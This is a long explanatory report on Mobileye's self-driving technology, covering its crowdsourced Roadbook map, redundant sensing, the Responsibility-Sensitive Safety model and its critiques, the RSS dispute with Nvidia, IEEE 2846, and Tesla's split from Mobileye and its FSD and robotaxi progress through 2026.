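Any one car measures a signpost's position with some error. When hundreds of cars pass the same signpost, their errors largely cancel out, so the map can be more accurate than any single measurement. A car that receives this map, called the Roadbook, works out its own position to within centimeters by comparing the landmarks in its camera image with those in the map.

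Repeated trips also show how people drive. Mobileye's map includes usual speeds, right of way and which traffic lights apply to which lanes. If drivers in the left lane keep stopping at a red light while those in the right lane continue, a computer can infer that the light applies only to the left lane, which it could not tell from a single picture. Where lane markings have worn away, a car can follow the path that earlier drivers took.

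Mobileye has collected 91.5 billion miles of road data since 2018, 38 percent of it in 2025. It estimates that the data covers more than 95 percent of the main roads in the United States and in Europe, about 0.8 million miles in each, and a large majority of the smaller ones. The data is probably weakest on quiet roads, where fewer cars pass to report a change. China restricts the export of data from cars, which makes a single worldwide map harder to maintain.

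The data also helps Mobileye train its AI. Nehushtan said the strategic value of adding REM to basic cameras lay mostly in getting more carmakers to upload data. Cloud-Enhanced customers therefore help build the map they pay Mobileye for.

### Who controls the data

Who legally owns each car's reports depends on the carmaker's contract with Mobileye. Mobileye's control over the finished map, the Roadbook, is much clearer. It combines the reports, runs the map on cloud servers rented from Amazon, and plans to earn money from map-based upgrades. It also tells investors that the map gives it a lasting competitive advantage, which would make little sense if customers could take the map elsewhere.

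In the early agreements, a carmaker could negotiate some use of the data for itself. BMW Group's *Crowd sourcing for automated driving* (2017) announced that new BMW models would collect REM data from 2018, and that anonymized data would also go to HERE. BMW, Audi and Daimler had bought HERE in 2015, so BMW would supply both Mobileye and a map company it partly owned. In return, BMW expected to offer its drivers live information on traffic, hazards and parking.

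Two months later Mobileye signed a deal with Nissan on what it called the same core principles as its two previous deals, with the data going into a "Global RoadBook" (Mobileye, 2017). Pooling the data matters most to a carmaker that wants to leave. It can stop its cars from sending new reports, but its old ones are already part of a map that includes every other customer's data, and that map would be very hard to rebuild from its own data alone.

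Drivers also have rights over their data, at least in Europe, where privacy law covers any data that someone could trace to a person. REM reports are anonymized and mostly describe the road. The video Mobileye records while developing a system is more sensitive because it can show faces and license plates.

### Compound AI

The map is one part of what Mobileye calls Compound AI, a design in which several programs work on the same driving task and check one another. The main alternative is a single neural network that developers train end to end to turn camera images into a path for the car. It learns mostly from recordings of human driving, so developers don't have to define a lane or a pedestrian for it.

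The single network works directly from the image, so it can use details that a system of separate parts can lose. In such a system, each part passes on only a simplified description. A planner that receives "pedestrian, 1.2 meters from the curb" can't account for the pedestrian looking at a phone unless an engineer thought to include that. The single network also tends to improve as developers add data and computing power.

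Mobileye objects that a network may learn a shortcut, such as moving off when the neighboring cars do instead of when the light turns green, and that this would look fine in most recordings. The company also objects that a network may copy common human mistakes, such as rolling through stop signs, and that developers have to find and fix failures in rare situations one at a time.

Mobileye addresses rare cases through what it calls abstraction. For example, a network trained only on upright trucks may not recognize one lying on its side, but a program that measures which parts of the road are free only has to detect something solid ahead. It can treat the overturned truck as an ordinary obstacle without retraining.

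Mobileye also uses end-to-end networks. Its camera software runs them alongside more traditional methods and compares the results. The company trains its driving-decision software in a simulation full of virtual road users, where the software accumulates an enormous number of driving hours overnight. Mobileye and the single-network developers therefore disagree mostly about whether an independent component should be able to override the network. The drawback of Mobileye's design is that every additional part needs its own upkeep, and the company has to decide in advance which part takes precedence when two give conflicting results.

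### What a carmaker can program

In its early years, Mobileye sold a closed product. The chip came with Mobileye's software and produced a list of results, such as the position of each lane edge and vehicle. The carmaker's engineers could decide how to use these results, but they could not change how the chip produced them.

Mobileye has opened the system in two ways since then, beginning with the EyeQ5 generation. Its 2022 software kit lets carmakers run their own programs on the chip. The Driving Experience Platform (DXP), which Mobileye offers with its more advanced systems, lets them adjust how the car drives. A carmaker can decide how the car responds to traffic signals and other vehicles, and when it should give way or go first. These settings can vary by country, road type or weather. For example, a sports car brand could have its cars overtake trucks more readily than a family brand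 would.

Mobileye keeps perception, the prediction of what other road users intend, and the core of the driving decisions closed to carmakers. It calls these the "objective, universal" aspects of driving and the rest the carmaker's own. The two categories overlap, because whether to go first at an intersection depends on what the other driver is likely to do. A carmaker that controls the choice but not the prediction therefore controls only part of the decision.

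On Mobileye's own scale, where a "black box" is closed and a software development kit is open, DXP is less open than the kind of kit the company released in 2022. But neither DXP nor the kit would let a carmaker repair the perception software.

Mobileye has good reasons to keep the core closed. It can test the core once for all its customers, and a carmaker can change the car's driving style without repeating that work. Mobileye also designs the chip and software together, which saves money and power. It reports that EyeQ6 High handles ten times as many images per second as EyeQ5 High with twice the nominal computing power and 25 percent more electricity. In its own tests, the chip matches Orin X, a widely used Nvidia processor, at less than a quarter of the price. A customer that could move the software to any chip would lose much of this benefit.

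If the car brakes for shadows under bridges, the carmaker can only report the fault to Mobileye and wait for a fix, because its own engineers cannot correct it. The carmaker still has to certify the vehicle and answer to its owners, the same duties that led Ford and Fiat to take back control of their modules. Any program it writes for DXP also relies on Mobileye's interface, so it would have to rewrite at least some of the code to switch suppliers.

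Carmakers have more freedom with the sensors. Surround ADAS works with cameras and radars that the customer buys from other companies. Mobileye also sells its imaging radar separately, and in 2025 a large carmaker that had not been a customer chose it for a Level 3 system due in 2028. This sale is fully modular, because the carmaker gets one good part and can still choose the others. Mobileye's main products are less open, because the customer can change how the car drives but not what it perceives. That is enough for a carmaker that only wants its cars to feel distinctive, but not for one that wants to develop the technology.

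### Two independent views of the road

Carmakers cannot inspect or change the perception software, so they need another reason to trust it in a car that drives itself. Mobileye offers an argument about probability. In Chauffeur and Drive, one set of programs builds a picture of the surroundings from the cameras alone, and another builds one from radar and lidar. Mobileye calls this True Redundancy. A more common approach is to merge the data from all the sensors into one picture.

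Suppose, for illustration, that each picture misses something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, or about once in 27 years for a person who drives an hour a day. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

If a million cars each drove an hour a day, the cameras alone would fail 100 times a day, while both systems would fail together once every 100 days.

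The method is also meant to make testing practical. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a given number of hours, engineers need about three times that many hours without a failure. Mobileye had nearly 100 test vehicles in the United States in October 2025. Driving each for ten hours a day, it would need a month to test a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 hours, and more than 800 years to directly test a claim of less than one in 100 million hours.

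All of this depends on the two systems failing independently. Suppose 1 percent of failures have a shared cause that defeats both systems at once. These would occur at 1 percent of 1/10,000, or once in a million hours, and independent double failures would add almost nothing to that rate. The fleet would then have a double failure about once a day instead of once in 100 days, which removes 99 percent of the expected gain from having a second system. For shared failures to be as rare as independent double failures, no more than one failure in 10,000 could have a shared cause.

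Road tests cannot show that the overlap is this small. Engineers would have to observe about 30,000 camera failures and find that radar and lidar worked during every one. At one failure per 10,000 hours, this would take 300 million hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. They can save time by replaying difficult scenes from a library, but they must then assume that the library is representative of real driving. They must therefore argue for independence largely from the design.

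Low sun or fog that blinds a camera has little effect on radar, and Mobileye therefore says its imaging radar has "almost fully independent failure modes" from the cameras. The claim is plausible for weather, although lidar also uses light and suffers in fog, so radar provides most of the independence. The two systems could also fail together for reasons unrelated to the sensors. Chauffeur puts them on separate boards, which protects against a broken component, but both boards use EyeQ6 High, and a flaw in that chip's design could affect both. An error in the map could also mislead both. Given the limit of one in 10,000, even a slight dependence between the systems may be too much.

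The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A car that brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle will rarely miss one, but it will also brake for every false alarm from either system. If each system raises one false alarm every 10,000 hours, the car will brake needlessly once every 5,000 hours, which can cause a crash on a highway. If the car brakes only when both systems agree, it will almost never brake for a false alarm, but it will miss twice as many obstacles as it would with one system alone.

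Mobileye addresses this by adding a third system, in an arrangement it calls Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The primary system proposes a result and the guardian checks it. If the guardian rejects the result, the car uses the fallback's instead. A wrong result therefore requires two systems to fail at the same time. There are three possible pairs, so with the same illustrative numbers, missed obstacles and false alarms would each occur about three times in 100 million hours. This handles false alarms well, but it requires three systems that fail independently, which is harder to achieve than two.

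Tesla's camera-only design represents the objection that extra sensors cost money in every car, and that a developer could spend that money improving the camera system instead. Shashua replied in October 2025 that with a single type of sensor, each further reduction in errors takes ever more data and computing power. He said public records of Tesla's software put it "orders of magnitude" short of what driving without supervision requires. But those records came from Tesla owners who chose to report their trips, and Shashua was judging a competitor. His general point is still sound, because going from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in a million hours with a single system means removing 99 of every 100 remaining errors, and the last ones are the rarest and hardest to find.

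Mobileye's results do not yet settle the argument. Mobileye and Volkswagen have set a separate target for the average time between failures for each type of accident, which is more careful than using one target for all of them. Shashua expected to meet the targets and begin removing safety drivers in one American city in the first half of 2026, but as of October 2026 the company had not yet begun operating without them.

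A car can sense the road perfectly and still pull out too soon, and a second set of sensors would not prevent that. For driving decisions, Mobileye relies on RSS, its published rules for how much distance a car must keep and when it may go first.

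## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a published model for the whole industry

Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017 as a proposal for every self-driving car, including its competitors'. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that nobody could drive enough test miles to prove that a car makes safe decisions. It proposes a mathematical definition of careful driving against which engineers could check those decisions instead.

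### Why test miles are not enough

Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a self-driving car would have to cover 30 million miles to show that it was as safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought the public would accept self-driving cars only if they were a thousand times safer than human drivers, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles. A firm conclusion would take about three times as much driving.

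Any change to the planning software would restart the count, because the new version might fail in new ways. Old recordings are of little use for testing it, since other drivers react to what the car does. In simulation, engineers can check that the virtual drivers respond realistically to the current software, but the next version may do something odd that nobody has modeled a response to.

The argument is strongest for deaths because they are rare. Injuries are more common, so a company with a large fleet can compare its injury record with human drivers' far sooner, as Waymo now does. The thousandfold target was also the paper's own choice, inspired by standards for aircraft and airbags. But a company needs a large driverless fleet to rely on its crash record, and Mobileye still doesn't have one.

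### The five rules

No self-driving car can promise never to crash. On a highway with cars on every side, it may have no escape if one of them swerves into it. The paper therefore set a different goal: the car should never cause a crash, and should allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. This is an interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they could harm others. The paper turned it into five rules, which in plain words are:

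1. Stay far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes hard.
2. Leave enough room at the side, and do not cut in on other drivers.
3. Do not insist on right of way. A car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the intersection.
4. Take extra care where the view is blocked, for example by a building at a junction.
5. Avoid a crash whenever possible, unless doing so would cause another one.

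RSS makes these rules precise by defining a safe distance along the road and a safe distance to the side. A situation is dangerous only when two cars are closer than both safe distances, because they must be close in both directions to collide. Each car must then make a "proper response", usually braking, until the danger is over. If they collide, any car that failed to make its proper response is responsible under RSS.

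The proof that this works starts with a car at a safe distance. If the distance later becomes too short, the proper response lets the car stop in time or restore the gap, and the same reasoning then applies to the next danger. If all road users follow the rules, none collide, a result the paper calls "utopia". The car can also check each neighbor separately and obey the strictest limit, so it does not have to predict how the drivers around it will react to one another.

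### The safe following distance

The first rule is the easiest to write as a formula. The smallest safe gap between two cars driving in the same direction is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ (the Greek letter rho): the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
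- b_min: the least braking the rear car commits to after that time
- b_max: the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 meters per second squared. The rear car travels 21 meters and speeds up to 22 meters per second before it brakes, then needs another 60.5 meters to stop. The front car stops in 25 meters. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters. If the rear car's minimum braking, b_min, is 6 instead of 4, the gap falls to 36.3 meters.

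Mobileye compares this rule with the "two-second rule" for human drivers, which gives 40 meters at this speed. Changing a single number can make the formula more or less cautious than the two-second rule. The table shows the effect of other choices at the same speed. The last column assumes that every car is 4.5 meters long and keeps exactly this gap.

| ρ (s) | b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
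|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 | 2.8 | 1,180 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 36.3 | 1.8 | 1,760 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 22.0 | 1.1 | 2,720 |
| 1 | 4 | No limit | 81.5 | 4.1 | 840 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 117.0 | 5.9 | 590 |

With no limit on b_max, the car treats every vehicle ahead as stationary. A b_min of 2 might suit a car on snow that is following one on clear road. A higher b_min shortens the required gap, but the car must also brake harder whenever the actual gap becomes too short, which is unpleasant for passengers and risky if another vehicle is close behind.

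The mathematics has held up fairly well. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that a car obeying the rule for following distance does not hit the car ahead. But Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has better brakes. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision while both are still moving.

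For example, suppose a car that can brake at 8 meters per second squared follows a truck that can brake at only 4, with the other values as before. The formula gives a safe gap of 1.25 meters. But the car would close in by 3 meters during its response time and another 4.5 meters before slowing to the truck's speed, so it needs 7.5 meters. The 2017 proof had assumed that the front vehicle brakes harder, and Koopman and colleagues proposed an extra term for cases where the rear vehicle does. Weast worked for Intel, so Mobileye's parent company helped find and fix the problem.

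### Why a supplier would publish its rules

A carmaker that buys a self-driving system may have to defend in court the decisions of software that its engineers did not write and cannot inspect. A recognized definition of careful driving would give its lawyers a standard to cite. Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017) reported that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety was meant to bring certainty about liability and blame.

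Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* suggests that RSS could lead to a formal "seal of safety" that would help carmakers keep their risk very low. To support this, Mobileye applied the model to 37 situations that, according to the US road safety regulator, precede about 99.4 percent of light-vehicle crashes, aiming to show that RSS assigns blame as a person would. Courts do not have to accept the result, but every customer could use the same argument, and it would be more persuasive if competitors had accepted the rules too.

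Publishing the rules could also make Mobileye's design the reference for everyone else. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposed using RSS in ordinary cars with human drivers. Automatic emergency braking typically acts one or two seconds before a predicted collision. If a car at 10 meters per second follows another at 9.99, a system set to brake two seconds before a collision does nothing until the gap is 2 centimeters. An RSS-based system would brake earlier and more gently. The paper estimated that this would prevent about 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes, assuming the technology rarely fails.

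The full version of that proposal needs cameras all around the car and a map built from customers' data. Mobileye sells both, so a regulator that required the full version would also create demand for Mobileye's products.

### The dispute with Nvidia

By March 2019, the Chinese technology company Baidu and the supplier Valeo had publicly adopted RSS. China's ITS Industry Alliance, a standards body, had approved a working group on it and later issued a standard based on RSS, 0116-2019.

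That month Nvidia announced its own model, the Safety Force Field. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee et al., 2019) starts from the same premise as RSS, that a car cannot guarantee safety regardless of what others do, but can guarantee that it does not contribute to an unsafe situation. If every road user had that guarantee, there would be no collisions. *Planning Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ng and Fenton, 2019) describes the model as an independent supervisor of the main planning software. RSS can work the same way, on top of any planner.

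Shashua responded within days. In Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), he called Nvidia's model a close replica of RSS. He matched RSS's "proper response" to Nvidia's "safety procedure" and RSS's "danger threshold" to Nvidia's "critical moment". He said Nvidia had approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together on safety and then backed out. He also complained that Nvidia's paper left the safety procedure undefined apart from one simple example.

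Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. He said Shashua "is wrong in this matter" (Baumer, 2019, *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*). Huang said both companies used mathematics to prevent accidents but had different methods, and that the industry should encourage new ideas.

The two models look alike in outline, and Shashua was right that RSS came first. But his article weakened his case for a shared standard. He wrote that the safety of automated vehicles "should not be proprietary", and then that Mobileye had obtained intellectual property rights to protect its investment in RSS. Competitors could read the rules but could not be sure they were allowed to use them, which gave Nvidia an obvious reason to develop its own model, however much it took from Mobileye's.

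### IEEE 2846

Work on an industry standard began in January 2020 at IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also publishes technical standards. Mobileye led the working group through Intel, with Weast as chair. Waymo supplied a vice chair, and AMD, Aurora, Nuro and Rivian joined later that year.

The group's plans became less favorable to any single model. Its early scope included defining an example model that met the standard (IEEE, 2020), and RSS would have been an obvious candidate. By the end of the year, the group had reviewed RSS, the Safety Force Field, Rulebooks and other approaches, and had listed what they had in common (IEEE, 2021).

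IEEE published the standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of traffic situations, it specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model must consider, such as how hard they might brake and how quickly they respond. This is the central idea of RSS, but a company can meet the standard with a different model. A companion paper applies the standard to several models. When Weast stepped down that year, Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair, according to IEEE (2022).

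Mobileye therefore got an industry standard that addresses the same questions as RSS but does not adopt Mobileye's answers. This helps carmakers, who can now compare suppliers on common terms, more than it helps Mobileye stand out from Nvidia or Waymo.

### Errors in what the car measures

The proof assumes that the car has accurate positions and speeds for other road users, so it does not cover a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. According to the IEEE working group's web page, IEEE 2846 also excludes perception errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Mobileye's main reply is redundant sensing, which helps only to the extent that its two views of the road are independent.

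Even a car that detects everything around it cannot measure every value in the formula. Koopman and colleagues point out that it cannot measure how well the car ahead can brake, and may not have data on the condition of its own brakes. Slopes, bends, worn tires and wet brakes all change the stopping distance. Assuming the worst case for every value would make the gap so long that few people would want the car.

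They suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own strict values, and proving the car safe within each one. It remains uncertain whether the car has identified its current category correctly, but that is one specific question engineers can test.

Another extension, PURSS, deals with perception directly. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), it compares the actions RSS would allow in the scene the car perceived with those it would allow in the real scene. An action allowed only in the perceived scene is a possible danger. The perception system's confidence gives a minimum probability that the permitted actions are safe, but this minimum is useful only if the system is not overconfident.

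### Who chooses the values

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the model's parameter values, because these determine what one driver may assume about another. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) adds that the values can vary with what people expect in different places. IEEE 2846 names the assumptions but leaves developers to find suitable numbers, and a separate guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find them.

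Without official values, two cars can both follow RSS and differ greatly in caution. Cautious settings also reduce traffic flow. In the table, raising b_min from 4 to 6 lets almost 50 percent more cars use the lane. Mobileye argues that computers can keep shorter gaps just as safely because they can respond faster and brake more effectively than most people. Raising b_min to 6 and halving the response time shortens the gap to 22 meters, close to that in ordinary traffic. The argument is less convincing on snow, where grip limits braking.

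Recent research has tried to make the model less conservative. *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic prediction system, estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recorded movements of nearby vehicles and uses different settings for highways and cities. This makes the values more realistic, but if most drivers follow too closely, a model that learns from them may treat that as reasonable.

*ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS to generate difficult test scenes but finds the standard distances too cautious for that purpose. It calculates a second, much shorter distance for cars that react instantly and brake as hard as physically possible. That distance is zero for two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes, so all 56.5 meters in the earlier example are a margin for slow reactions and gentle braking. Scenes that fall between the two distances are useful tests because they are dangerous, but a good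 enough driver could still avoid a crash.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to cars that run some of their driving software on remote computers. Connection delays lengthen the car's response time. At 20 meters per second, each extra tenth of a second adds about 3 meters to the following distance the formula requires.

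### Blame and harm

A car can follow RSS and still hit someone. Under RSS, the car is not responsible if a pedestrian steps off the sidewalk against a red light, too close for the car to stop, so it may pass people on the sidewalk at normal speed. Human drivers do this too, and traffic would hardly move otherwise, but a careful driver might slow down for a child who looked about to run. Rule 5 requires the car to avoid the child if it can, but once the child is in the road it may be too late.

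Under RSS, nobody is clearly responsible for some crashes. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped vehicle, and the car behind it hits that vehicle. The second driver was entitled to assume that the first was keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and the first was not involved in the collision. The paper allows this outcome because the alternative is for drivers always to leave enough room to stop for a hidden stationary car. At 30 meters per second, stopping takes about 45 meters even with very strong brakes, which is more room than many highway drivers leave.

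*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticizes RSS for sometimes blaming a driver who helped someone by breaking its rules. For example, RSS forbids the front car to brake harder than b_max, so a driver who did so to save a child and was then hit from behind would have broken the rules. The paper proposes judging responsibility by how much each road user's movement reduced the options open to others.

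Mobileye concedes that RSS may assign blame only to the car with right of way where most people would also blame the car that pulled out, but says the model never absolves a self-driving car that a person would hold at fault, so the car drives as if it will be blamed. That makes sense as a driving rule, but it is less useful to a carmaker that wants to know its liability in advance, because a court may divide the blame differently.

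## Tesla: a customer that left to build its own system

Mobileye lost Tesla as a customer in 2016, a year before publishing its rules on who causes a crash. Tesla had used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip since 2014 in Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Tesla combined the chip's output with radar data, wrote the software that steered the car, and decided how strictly the car checked that the driver was paying attention. In October 2015, Tesla used a software update to turn on automatic steering in cars that people already owned.

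Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted only seven months before the partnership ended that the company would continue with Mobileye, according to *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech* (Korosec, 2016).

### The crash in Florida

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a truck trailer turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. He had been traveling at 74 miles per hour where the limit was 65. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated.

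The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. The board named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and ignore Tesla's instructions.

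That criticism concerned Tesla's choices, not Mobileye's chip. The agency also sent recommendations to five other makers of cars with Level 2 systems, including BMW, Nissan and Volkswagen, so it did not see the problem as Tesla's alone. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, ran a separate investigation of 43,781 Tesla cars and closed it in January 2017 without seeking a recall (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017).

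### Two accounts of the break

Mobileye announced the end of the partnership in July 2016. One of its executives said that more advanced automation put the company's reputation at stake and required closer partnerships than suppliers and carmakers usually have. He gave the new collaboration with BMW and Intel as an example. But ITPro's *Tesla Autopilot supplier Mobileye cuts ties with electric car maker* noted that nobody from Mobileye would explain what caused the split, although several analysts and investors asked. Tesla said Mobileye could not keep up with its product changes, and Musk called the parting "inevitable", as Fortune (2016) reported.

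In September the two companies quarreled in public. Shashua told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". A Tesla spokeswoman answered that Mobileye had learned Tesla was developing its own vision system and had tried to make Tesla stop, pay more and use Mobileye's products in future cars. She said in Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016) that Mobileye withdrew support for future hardware when Tesla refused, and only then implied that safety was the reason.

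Mobileye replied the next day that it had raised concerns about hands-free use with Musk in May 2015, and that he had agreed after a meeting that drivers would keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla launched Autopilot with a hands-free mode anyway. Mobileye said that after the Florida crash, Tesla blamed first the camera and then the radar, which convinced Mobileye that the relationship could not continue. It said it knew little about Tesla's vision project except that a small team was working on it.

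Mobileye probably did warn Tesla against enabling hands-free driving. Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016) reported that Mobileye described the warnings in a securities filing, where a false statement can have legal consequences, and the NTSB later criticized the same weakness in Autopilot. But Mobileye kept working with Tesla for months after the hands-free launch, so its safety concerns alone did not end the partnership. Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016) noted that Mobileye's statement did not address Tesla's most serious accusation, that Mobileye had threatened to cut off EyeQ3 chips for existing models unless Tesla committed to later products.

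The two accounts are compatible, and both describe a dispute about control. Mobileye wanted more say over how Tesla used its chip than the contract gave it, because a crash would also damage Mobileye's reputation. Tesla wanted to change its vision software whenever it liked, which the closed chip didn't allow.

### What Tesla developed itself

Tesla moved to its own system in stages. It used Nvidia computers from late 2016 and began installing one of its own design in 2019. Changing suppliers did not solve the problem of inattentive drivers. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers a March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a 2017 Tesla on Autopilot drove into a highway barrier and the driver died.

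Tesla now designs its cars, their computers and the driving software. It trains the software in its own data centers and uses it to run a robotaxi service. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists two training centers in Texas with a combined capacity of more than 205 megawatts. The company had more than doubled its computing capacity there in six months. It is also building a chip factory in Austin, so it may eventually make the kind of chip it used to buy from Mobileye.

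This gives Tesla some advantages that a supplier cannot easily match. The Model 3 and Model Y made up 98 percent of its deliveries in the third quarter of 2026, so its engineers can concentrate on a few combinations of cameras and computers, while Mobileye has to fit its systems to many carmakers' models. Tesla can also send new driving software to its cars without negotiating with anyone, as it first did in 2015.

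Tesla also keeps its data to itself. It has delivered more than 10 million cars, while about 8 million contributed to Mobileye's maps in 2025. The numbers are not strictly comparable, since some Teslas are old or off the road. But a carmaker of Tesla's size can collect data on a similar scale without sharing it with competitors, which weakens one of the main arguments for buying from a supplier.

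Developing its own system is very expensive for Tesla. The company spent about $7.1 billion on research and development in the first nine months of 2026 and delivered 1.32 million cars, or more than $5,300 per car. Mobileye's research spending in 2025 was about $32 for each system it shipped. Tesla's budget also covers new vehicles, batteries and humanoid robots, and most of Mobileye's systems are far simpler. But even if only a quarter of Tesla's spending went on self-driving, that would be over $1,300 per car. 苏 (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that Tesla's research spending rose 69 percent in the third quarter while its operating profit fell by more than half.

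Because Tesla builds its own self-driving system, it alone is responsible for delivering what it promises, and it has no supplier to share the cost if its older computers prove inadequate. In Tesla's *Earnings call Q3 2025* (2025), Musk told investors that a software update would turn millions of existing Teslas into fully self-driving cars. A year later, customers still had to supervise them. Owners of cars with the older AI3 computer received a reduced version of the latest software, adapted to its weaker hardware. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported that in October 2026 Tesla passed over a popular question about upgrading these cars while promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027.

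### Driving with cameras alone

Mobileye wants two independent views of the road in any car that drives itself, but Tesla has moved toward relying on cameras alone. It stopped fitting radar to its North American Model 3 and Model Y in 2021, and its robotaxis also rely on cameras. Musk argues that people drive by sight, and that when radar and cameras conflict, the computer has to choose between them. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car, so people who buy ordinary Teslas help develop the robotaxi system.

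The main objection is that conditions that blind one camera may also blind the others. In October 2024 the US regulator opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. All four cars were using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software. A human driver can sometimes compensate for a blinded camera, but a robotaxi has no driver, so it has to detect when its view is too poor and slow down or stop.

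More sensors do not automatically solve this, because a second sensor helps only if the software acts on its data. The car in the Florida crash had both a camera and a radar, and it still did not brake.

Tesla has made the camera-only approach look more credible than it did when Shashua dismissed it in October 2025. Within a year Tesla was carrying passengers without a supervisor in the car, which Mobileye had not done with its more elaborate set of sensors. However, most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, so their record gives little evidence of how well the approach works in snow.

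### Subscribers and robotaxis in late 2026

FSD is a Level 2 system despite its name, and Tesla states in its documents that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous". At the end of September 2026, it had 1.74 million active users, counting both subscribers and outright buyers, 67 percent more than a year earlier. More than three quarters of new Teslas in North America came with a subscription. In the European Union, FSD was available in nine countries and had over 100,000 users.

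SuperVision, Mobileye's closest equivalent to FSD, had reached about 350,000 cars in total by the end of 2025. Tesla added 260,000 FSD users in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla can offer the software to every buyer and existing owner, while Mobileye can sell SuperVision only through carmakers that design a model around it.

The robotaxi service is much smaller but growing quickly. Tesla started it in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, each with an employee on board to monitor the driving. By July 2026 it listed six metropolitan areas with some unsupervised service: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. It still used safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. It added Fort Worth in November, bringing the total to eight, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026).

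Mileage is a better measure than the number of cities, because a city can have a handful of driverless cars or hundreds. The table gives the total distance Tesla has reported.

| Date in 2026 | Total robotaxi miles | Supervision in the car |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | More than 380,000 | None |
| September 30 | Nearly 2 million | None |
| October 18 | 3.1 million | None |
| December 2 | More than 10 million | Unclear |

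The December figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether the figure included supervised trips or testing. To reach 10 million without them, the fleet would have had to average almost 1.1 million miles a week from mid-October, about twice the 558,000 miles of its best week until then. That is possible at the recent rate of growth but far from certain.

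In late October Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla drove 438,000 unsupervised miles in Austin in one week. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that the chart Musk was replying to compared this with Waymo's spring average in the city, about 406,000 miles a week. Across the country, Waymo had averaged 3.9 million miles a week, seven times Tesla's best week.

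The size of the fleet is also uncertain. In early December, Robotaxi Tracker, a volunteer project that uses public data and sightings, counted more than 1,300 vehicles. They include the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, which joined the service in Austin on September 3 and later in Dallas. By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, 285 of them in a single day, but riders had seen only 518 (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders will have missed some of the rest, and others were probably not yet in service.

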